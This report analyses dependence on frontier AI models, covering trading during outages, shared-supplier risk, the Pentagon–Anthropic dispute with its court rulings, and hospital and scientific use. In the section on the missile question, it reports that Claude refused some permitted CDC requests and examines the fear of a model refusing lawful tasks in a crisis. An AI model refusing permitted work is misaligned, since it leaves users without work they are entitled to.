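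Outages provide evidence of what happens within hours of losing a model, the timescale that matters most in an emergency. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined US share trading while ChatGPT was down. Chong's account of the study, *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports that eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, cut trading volume by roughly 10%. For comparison, earlier research found that a power cut affecting 0.5% of US electricity customers lowered turnover by 3% to 7% on its first full day. The marked decline in trading began about 30 minutes into a ChatGPT outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The decline was sharper for companies that had just published news.

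Many of these investors evidently did not find a replacement within two hours. They may not have needed one, since an investor can often wait and trade later in the day. A doctor or a network defender may not be able to wait. The outages also date from 2023, when people had fewer alternatives to ChatGPT but used AI for less of their work.

### Losing one company or all of them

A second supplier protects a user only if the two are unlikely to fail together. In an invented example, two suppliers are each down on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both are down on 0.01% of days, or about once in 27 years. If half of each supplier's failures instead come from a cloud company that serves them both, they are down together on about 0.5% of days, or nearly twice a year, even though neither has become less reliable.

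The cloud companies that OpenAI and Anthropic share are a real example of such a cause. A customer's own internet connection is another, because its failure cuts off every hosted model at once. One company's failure can also overload the others. According to Menlo Ventures' figures, businesses spend more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's and Google's combined. If spending roughly tracks demand for computing, and all of Anthropic's customers switched to the other two at once, the load on those two would more than double. A backup plan that works when one customer tests it might therefore fail when every customer needs it.

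For most countries, a political decision could also cause several suppliers to fail at once. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) classes the United States and China as producer states and all other countries as dependent to varying degrees. The two producers control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models. If a British agency held contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the US government alone could restrict all three.

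Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June 2026 directive turned a theoretical risk of dependency into a demonstrated one. It showed that allies can lose access within days, but not that losing access is very disruptive, and Hua's developers barely slowed down. The two findings are compatible because the directive affected one company's newest models and left older and competing ones available. Woodward and Rogoyski call the security exposure a future risk, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, but they expect the exposure to grow as models improve.

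### The dispute over monoculture

Critics of heavy reliance on one algorithm have called it a monoculture, a term from agriculture for a single crop planted everywhere, which one disease can destroy. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, listed market concentration and single points of failure among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. The fear is that a flaw in one widely used model could cause failures in many places at once.

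Nagaraj and Lee (2026) express this fear mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. The two economists, who work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity, consider a population of AI agents that all run on the same model. Ordinary errors average out as the population grows, but a fault in the shared model does not, because it affects every agent. Adding agents therefore cannot reduce the worst-case loss below a certain floor. They conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any single model in advance. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it shows how such a risk would behave but not how large it is.

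Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different model, and each model fails independently on 1% of days. On average, one hospital is without its model on any given day, and its neighbours can help. The chance that ten or more are without one on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 hospitals share one model that also fails on 1% of days, the average number of hospital-days lost is the same, but the losses all fall on three or four days a year when every hospital is affected and none can take another's patients.

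Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the critics have overstated their case. They warn against a quick analogy with crops and examine what would happen if every employer used the same hiring algorithm. The most prominent objection is that a candidate whom the algorithm ranks low will be rejected everywhere. They answer that the number of jobs does not change. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without work whether the firms share an algorithm or use 90 different ones. A candidate who narrowly loses at the first firm will probably be the top choice at the next, since the winner has left the pool.

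Hedden and Raghavan's reply is convincing for hiring, but it does not refute the warning about simultaneous failure when a model is cut off. In hiring, one applicant's loss is another's gain, so the total stays fixed. When a shared model fails, all its users lose the service at once and nobody gains what they lost, so the total falls.

They also point out that a single shared algorithm can make discrimination and other faults easier to detect. The same might be true of technical faults, because one heavily used model gets more scrutiny than a hundred obscure ones. The hospitals in the example would be better off sharing a model if it failed on 0.01% of days instead of 1%, at least if a day without any working model were bad but not catastrophic.

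Hedden and Raghavan also concede that a variety of algorithms has an informational advantage, because different algorithms make different mistakes. They suggest that a single system could keep this advantage by combining many algorithms, though they doubt whether this is practical. The availability of such a system would depend heavily on its design. A system that needs an answer from every member is more fragile than a single model, because it stops whenever any member fails. If it can carry on with the members that still respond, it has a built-in fallback and s is close to zero.

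A shared model can also cause harm while it is working, by leading its users to act alike. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that small investors' trades began to follow a measure of AI sentiment almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and stopped following it during outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) uses 21 full outages from 2023 and 2024 to argue that such herding adds a new risk to the whole market. A cut-off would interrupt this harm, so a rule that kept the model running at all times would not reduce it.

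## Dependence in defence

In early 2026, US defence officials realised that they might lose Claude, the only frontier model on their classified networks. The dispute that followed between the Pentagon and Anthropic produced sworn statements and two major court rulings, so outsiders know more about it than about most cases of dependence in government.

### How Claude became the only option

Anthropic reached the classified networks through companies that were already there. US intelligence agencies formed a partnership with Amazon in 2013, and Amazon built cloud systems for secret material over the following years. It invested billions of dollars in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. This made it easier for Anthropic to enter military systems, according to a source cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, which carries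 reporting by the Washington Post. Claude reached those networks in late 2024 through a Palantir platform that already had military and intelligence users.

A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. National security users have had their own version of Claude, called Claude Gov, since March 2025, and that July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that no other AI model was authorised for classified work until shortly before March 2026.

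Anthropic says the military has used Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare. Claude was first used in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an April court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Palantir reportedly used it during the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In March, according to Ma, the military was still using Claude in the war on Iran, where AI helped identify potential targets quickly.

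These accounts don't show how much of the work Claude did. It might have summarised reports for a planner, who could have read them herself with a few more hours, or it might have sorted thousands of possible targets faster than any staff could. The military would have depended on it far more in the second case.

After the Venezuela raid, someone at Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's use in it. A Palantir executive took this as a sign of disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic says the inquiry was routine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on a podcast in March that he had wondered what would happen if the software "went down" or refused a request during the next such operation. He went to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the leadership had what Michael called a "whoa moment" when it realized it had no alternative supplier.

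Michael was defending a week-old ban on Anthropic, so he had a reason to make the danger sound serious. But he was also admitting a failure of planning in his own department, which makes his account more credible. The California court found that he had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop the use it had asked about, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use. The court could not tell from the record whether the original question concerned Claude's ability, the legality of the raid or something else. Claude had been on classified networks for over a year by then, and the leadership noticed how much depended on it only because of a supplier's question, rather than an outage or a drill.

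### The missile question

Michael and Amodei had already clashed in early December 2025 over a hypothetical missile attack, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). Michael asked whether Anthropic's ban on use in autonomous weapons meant it would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with the company's view said it had offered an exception for missile defence.

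The Washington Post's account differs in the details. The weapon is an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting takes place in January. A defence official paraphrased Amodei's answer as an invitation to call Anthropic and work it out. Anthropic called both this account and Semafor's "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence.

Michael's later sworn statement to the California court supports Semafor's date. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. But he is an interested party, and the court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. What Amodei said is still in dispute.

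The contract drafts matter more than the remark. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which would leave officers only minutes to decide how to respond. An exception written into the contract would apply immediately, but one that required a phone call might come too late.

The missile story and Michael's podcast remarks combine three separate worries. One is that the service fails, perhaps because an attack destroys the data centre. Anthropic's permission would then be irrelevant, and the military would need a copy of the model elsewhere or a second system already running.

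A model might also refuse a task that the contract allows. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. The Pentagon tests every new Claude model on prompts that resemble real tasks, so it can look for such refusals beforehand. But no test covers every situation, and there would be no time to fix a refusal during a missile attack.

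The remaining worry is that the company forbids the use. On Claude Gov, only the contract could do this, because the built-in monitoring could record risk scores but not block anything. If an officer had breached the contract by using Claude to defend against a missile, Claude would have answered unless its training made it refuse, and the legal dispute would have come later. The prohibition could still have done harm before an attack, for example if Palantir had left Claude out of a missile-defence system because the contract seemed to rule it out.

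The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Such a clause removes the company's prohibitions on lawful uses, but it can't prevent an outage, and it prevents the model from refusing requests only if the company also retrains it.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic's existing terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and the company agreed to drop all restrictions except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

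Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until about 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused on 26 February.

On the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, but that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The company later told the appeals court that this was contradictory, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.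 If Claude was a danger to military systems, it is hard to see why the Pentagon would run it for another six months during a war. The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon could not replace it sooner.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The company had to challenge the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

The California court provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. MeriTalk reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with the military's supply of vital AI technology in wartime. The designation therefore continued to bar contractors from using Claude on Pentagon contracts.

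### Two rulings on a supplier's influence

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had produced no evidence for this and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. She pointed out that on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

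Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. She accepted that it could choose any supplier, but objected to the much broader measures it had taken.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks. He also held that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

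According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber". It was therefore not persuaded by Anthropic's inability to reach an installed copy.

Different definitions explain much of the disagreement between the courts. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

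| Issue | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Kind of conduct | Covert sabotage or subversion | Any manipulation that denies or disrupts use, whatever the motive |
| Future versions of Claude | No urgent threat, because the Pentagon tests them and decides when to install them | A continuing risk, because Anthropic decides how to train them |
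| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The majority was right that whoever trains a model influences what it will do. But OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models, so the Pentagon would be exposed to their decisions too. *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that two of the judges suggested at the May hearing that the unpredictability of AI, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, might justify the designation. All these companies' models are unpredictable. The distrust set Anthropic apart, and it came largely from the company's refusal to sign. The court's account of training is a good reason not to depend on a single developer, but a weaker reason to exclude one, because removing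 Anthropic protects the Pentagon from Anthropic's decisions but leaves it more reliant on the remaining suppliers.

CCIA, which had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, notes that the majority read "deny" in its ordinary sense, as declining to grant something. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, and she warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

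On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026) adds in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, although Congress's statements suggest that it had other threats in mind. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are few to base a forecast on, and the judges may be more cautious about military procurement.

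### Replacing Claude

Civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The office that manages the federal workforce blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after Trump's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", work that would have been more useful before the cut-off.

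It is easier for an agency to stop using a model than to replace it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, told its teams to pause work that used Claude, so some of them may have had no fallback for a time. One of Anthropic's partners, however, moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced disrupted workflows and might have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. The associations were supporting Anthropic's case, but the problems they described are plausible for software built around one model.

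Replacement was harder for the military. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. That deadline may be the best public indication of how long officials thought an orderly change would take, though it could simply be a round number. The Pentagon could keep using Claude during those months, so it avoided most of the loss that a sudden cut-off would have caused. It would not have had that transition period if an outage had occurred in the first week of the Iran war.

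Michael conceded that Claude was "deeply embedded" in the department. One reason, he said, was that other AI companies had done less to send engineers to work with customers. A new supplier would therefore have to match both Claude and the help Anthropic's staff gave. Officers would also have to learn how the new model fails.

Competitors were nevertheless ready to sign. By 24 February, a senior Pentagon official had told Albergotti that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified settings. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and the Pentagon was also trying to bring in Google. Michael said he wanted all of them on the same terms because "I need redundancy".

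A signed contract does not mean that a model is working on a classified network. The reports by Ma and Albergotti date from the first days of the change, too early to show how well the substitutes did Claude's work. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of Claude and its replacements on the same planning or targeting task. If the Pentagon has made one, it has good reason to keep the results secret, since an enemy could use them to find weaknesses in the new systems.

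According to Albergotti, Claude reached classified users through Amazon's top-secret cloud, and the substitutes may run on it too. If so, they would protect the Pentagon from one company's refusal or a contract dispute with it, but not from a failure of that cloud.

White House officials still discussed working with Anthropic on its newest model, Mythos, after the company announced it in April. The California court also cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. It also suggests that other models could replace Claude for established tasks but could not match Mythos at finding software flaws, which is presumably what the agency wanted it for.

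### Who should set the limits

The best argument for the Pentagon is that commanders have to know before an operation what their tools will do. A senior Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Thayer (2026) makes the same argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor the military relies on keeps control over lawful uses.

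Accountability supports the same conclusion. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut the budget, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. Also, if every supplier wrote its own rules, a weapon system that combined several models would have to comply with every set.

Anthropic's best reply is that it may know better than the Pentagon when Claude is unfit for a task, because it trains the model and studies how it fails. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said he was describing what the technology could safely do. The company had also disclosed its limits from the start, and the Pentagon had worked under those limits for about two years. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told the Washington Post that the way to deal with unacceptable terms was to cancel the contract.

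This reply is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. The Pentagon and Anthropic could run technical tests together to see whether Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer reliably enough, and an honest supplier should warn a customer who is about to misuse its product. The surveillance dispute is about whether the government should be free to compile lawfully obtained data on millions of Americans, which is a political question. Anthropic may well be right that the law is out of date, but training a model gives it no special authority on privacy.

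The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use. If so, the two restrictions would have constrained the military little in the short run. The real disagreement was over who would decide whether to allow these uses if the Pentagon changed its mind. Albergotti mentions an argument from the legal publication Lawfare that Congress should settle such matters, rather than a defence secretary and the head of a start-up. Congress has the authority that Anthropic lacks and is more independent of the military than the Pentagon, although it legislates slowly and the models change every few months.

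Ball's advice to cancel the contract works only if the customer has another supplier. While Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks, Anthropic's two restrictions in effect applied to all classified work with frontier models. With several suppliers, each company's terms cover only its own product, and the military can reject one company's terms without losing access to frontier models. But if the Pentagon insists that every supplier accept any lawful use, competition will not preserve the restrictions, and legislation will have to.

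The companies' employees may also impose limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, a leading robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned about a week after the company's deal with the Pentagon. She said that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation.

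## Dependence in healthcare and science

Unlike the Pentagon, a hospital may not know which frontier model it relies on, because the model is usually built into another company's software. Most American hospitals keep patients' charts in an electronic health record, a system that also handles orders, test results and messages. Epic, the largest supplier, has 43.7% of the acute-care hospital market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). In March 2026, Epic said that more than 85% of its customers were using its AI features.

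### The models inside hospital software

Epic began building large language models into its health record software in 2023, starting with a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages. McGunigal (2025), in *Healthcare Intelligence*, counted 374 Epic customers using generative AI by May 2025. Epic's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a secure pipeline for bringing in models "like GPT-4", so Epic can presumably change the model behind a feature without any action from each hospital. Smaller record companies have made similar arrangements. Elation Health, whose platform has more than 46,000 primary care clinicians, uses Claude to summarise charts, as Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* (2026) reports.

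Some hospital groups also buy from the developers directly. OpenAI (2026) launched ChatGPT for Healthcare in January with eight of them, including HCA Healthcare and Boston Children's Hospital. Since September, customers have been able to connect it to Epic and ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, according to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI lets the connection retrieve information but not place orders or change a chart. Banner Health, which runs 33 hospitals, has an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude.

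The most common use of generative AI in hospitals is note-taking. An "ambient" tool records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the doctor to check. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of hospitals using Epic had such a tool in June 2025. The figure may be somewhat high, because it counts every hospital in a group that had adopted a tool or was still installing one. Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor made up more than 80% of the installations. By February 2026, more than 600 health systems had adopted DAX Copilot, according to Healthcare Brew (2026).

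OpenAI names both Abridge and a competitor, Ambience, as users of its API, so a hospital that replaced one with the other might still depend on OpenAI. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much either product needs OpenAI's models. Abridge also has custom Nvidia models (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout*), so it might be able to keep part of its service running without OpenAI. Abridge has since moved from notes to advice. *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) describes a tool that draws on the patient's chart to support clinical decisions.

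The best national figures come from Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals, collected between April and October 2025, and found that 77% used generative AI. The share using generative AI built into the health record nearly doubled, from 31.5% in 2024 (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*) to 61% in 2025, which is very fast for hospitals. The 2026 paper describes use as more than doubling because it compares the 77% for all generative AI with the 31.5% for this narrower category. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used AI.

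None of these figures measures dependence. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) is one of the few papers to count how often clinicians use a model. A European university hospital installed Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 on its own machines and connected it to its Epic records system. Over five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it, or about three per person per month. More than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly, mostly to find information, summarise charts and draft notes. They evidently found it useful, but most could probably have worked without it for a week.

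### Delay, extra work and danger

The effect of a cut-off on a hospital depends on how it uses AI. The table groups the uses that Richwine and colleagues counted by the most likely first effect of losing them. The grouping is a judgement, because the hospitals reported only what they used AI for.

| Likely first effect | Use of AI | Share of US hospitals, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
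| Delay | Suggesting billing codes | 45% |
| Delay | Drafting messages to patients | 42% |
| Delay | Requesting insurers' approval for treatment | 30% |
| Extra work | Writing notes from conversations | 73% |
| Extra work | Drafting discharge summaries | 34% |
| Extra work | Summarising charts for nurses changing shift | 33% |
| Possible danger | Predicting which inpatients will get worse | 70% |
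| Possible danger | Helping to interpret medical images | 55% |
| Possible danger | Supporting clinical decisions | 54% |
| Possible danger | Recommending treatments | 41% |

Most of the dangerous uses of AI in hospitals do not involve a frontier model. Richwine and colleagues class risk prediction, image interpretation and treatment recommendations as predictive AI, narrower systems that find patterns in data, such as the early signs of sepsis. Only decision support can run on either predictive or generative AI. If OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped serving hospitals, sepsis alarms would probably keep working, but doctors would have to write their notes without AI.

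Extra work can become dangerous when nobody has time to do it. Suppose 40 doctors each save half an hour a day on notes by using an AI tool. Without the tool, they have to find 20 more hours a day between them, roughly the working day of two or three doctors. In an ordinary week they might stay late, but if the emergency department is full, they have to take the time from patient care.

Some of the lost work would not be done at all. Epic reports that when its visit summaries drew on other hospitals' notes, 68% of the users it surveyed had learned something about a patient that they would not otherwise have found. The company has a commercial interest in that result, and users may be wrong about what they would have missed. But the claim is plausible for a patient with hundreds of pages of records, and missing an allergy or overlooking a scan can cause serious harm.

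In Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*, Hain says that a clinician who sends every AI-drafted reply without editing it is using the tool incorrectly, and that hospitals have to monitor for this. Hospitals could use the records they already have from this monitoring to measure how much clinicians rely on the drafts and identify who is likely to struggle if the drafts stop.

Replacing a model in a clinical product also takes testing. According to Anthropic, Elation chose Claude after comparing its speed, reasoning and safety on real primary care work. A substitute would need to pass the same tests, or Elation would have to lower its standards during an emergency. A hospital cannot do this testing for a vendor, so it may get a replacement only as quickly as the vendor can provide one.

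### Evidence from lost tools

No published study appears to have taken a frontier model away from doctors and measured what happened to their patients. The nearest evidence is a study OpenAI cites, done with the primary care provider Penda Health, in which an assistant built on OpenAI's models reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. Those errors would presumably return if the clinics lost the assistant. Clinicians who had grown used to it might also make more errors than before they had it, and the best-known evidence on that comes from colonoscopy.

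In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection, which uses a narrow image-recognition system rather than a frontier model, marks suspicious spots on the video. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced this AI. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

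That is six fewer patients per hundred (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The result is worrying, but the study was not randomised and covered one country for half a year. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and detection may have varied with the season. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

A Norwegian trial has since reached a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it and after the researchers had taken it away. The measure was the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

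| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. The trial has weaknesses too. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all of them were learning throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

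Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that could reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors did some examinations without AI during the same months in which they used it for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Skill might therefore dip while doctors are used to the help and recover once it has gone for good. If so, the Polish figure is the better guide to the first days of a cut-off, which matter most in an emergency. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. It is also uncertain whether either result applies to reading charts and writing notes, which doctors practise in many other ways.

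A better-documented precedent for the failure of a shared supplier is the outage of 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Tully, Rao and colleagues had already been scanning hospitals' internet-facing services to detect ransomware attacks, so they had measurements from before, during and after the failure. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that they detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%.

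The researchers reviewed 1,098 disrupted services individually and judged that 239 directly concerned patient care, including systems for viewing scans, giving staff access to patient records and monitoring fetuses. Another 169 supported operations, such as staff scheduling. Most of the rest were irrelevant to patients or impossible to identify. About 58% of services recovered within six hours, but 8% took more than two days.

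Tully and colleagues, observing from outside, could see only that a service had stopped responding. Staff inside may have had a workaround, and the study did not measure whether patients were harmed. It covered only hospitals that use Epic. Its main lesson for AI is that unconnected hospitals can fail at the same time because of a product that few patients or doctors had heard of.

Technicians had to repair each crashed computer by hand, whereas the developer of a hosted frontier model can restore it for every hospital at once. A political or legal cut-off could still last weeks, and cyberattacks give an idea of how that would affect a hospital. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that cyberattacks force hospitals into downtime procedures for more than 24 days on average, at an average cost of $10 million. A hospital can get through a five-hour failure by postponing paperwork,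 but over 24 days the quality of the fallback matters much more.

Downtime procedures are the methods, often paper-based, that staff use to keep working when computers fail. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often underprepared to use them and that their use is associated with more medical errors. Neither Richwine and colleagues nor Everson and colleagues report how many hospitals' plans mention AI, and no national count seems to exist elsewhere.

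An ordinary plan for a record system outage also covers the loss of any AI built into that system, because everyone switches to paper. A failure is harder to handle when the record system works normally but the model behind one feature does not. Staff then have no obvious reason to declare an emergency, and some may not notice that the summary on the screen is yesterday's. A useful plan would list each feature that relies on an outside model and specify how staff will be alerted when it stops and who will do the work instead. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has begun to set certification rules for AI and could require such a plan.

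### How much scientists rely on the models

Scientists adopted frontier models at about the same time as hospitals, but more often by individual choice. In a worldwide survey, 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work in 2025, up from 37% in 2024, according to Issues in Science and Technology (2026). Only 27% thought they had adequate training.

The most detailed recent figures come from Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week, about a sixth of a 40-hour week. Google sells such tools, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. If their estimate is right, a scientist who lost all AI for 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 suspension,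 would have to find about 19 extra hours or let some work wait.

Codreanu and colleagues also asked about the scientists' untested hypotheses. About 41% said their backlog had grown and about 25% said it had shrunk. The study concludes that when AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. A backlog also makes losing access to a model less disruptive, because a laboratory with months of untested ideas can keep experimenting, at least if it doesn't need the model to run the experiments or analyse the results.

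Scientists now use the models for more than editing text. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic connected Claude to databases of preprints, clinical trials, drug targets and chemical compounds. In a video demonstration, Claude helped design the protocol for a mid-stage trial of a hypothetical Parkinson's drug and shortened the drafting. Anthropic supplied the video, so it shows what the company wants to sell rather than what drug firms routinely do. Anthropic's customers include AstraZeneca and Sanofi. If Claude became unavailable, their scientists could still search most of these databases themselves, as they did a few years ago.

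Researchers may not know the fallback models well. The Decoder reported that in a survey by the publisher Wiley in early 2025, 81% of the researchers who used AI used ChatGPT, and only about a third of respondents knew of alternatives such as Google's Gemini. Many have probably tried other models since, because the market has changed. Even so, a researcher who has to learn a new model during a crisis will work more slowly and make mistakes that an experienced user would catch.

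There is hardly any direct evidence of dependence in science. Surveys record use and estimated savings, but nobody seems to have compared laboratories that lost a model with laboratories that kept one. The closest evidence is on software, where the developers in Hua's study barely slowed down. A scientist who uses a model mainly to write code might manage as well as they did.

### When a study loses its model

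Scientific work has to be repeatable by other people, so a researcher may need the exact model used in an earlier study, including its faults, even when a better one is available. Hospitals and armies mostly do not have this problem. A hospital, for example, no longer needs its old model once it has moved to a better one.

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model that many researchers had studied. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the episode in *OpenAI's Policies Hinder Reproducible Research on Language Models* (2023). After protests, OpenAI let researchers apply to keep using the model. Developers now usually give months of notice, but peer review can take longer, so they can withdraw a model while a paper that relies on it is still under review.

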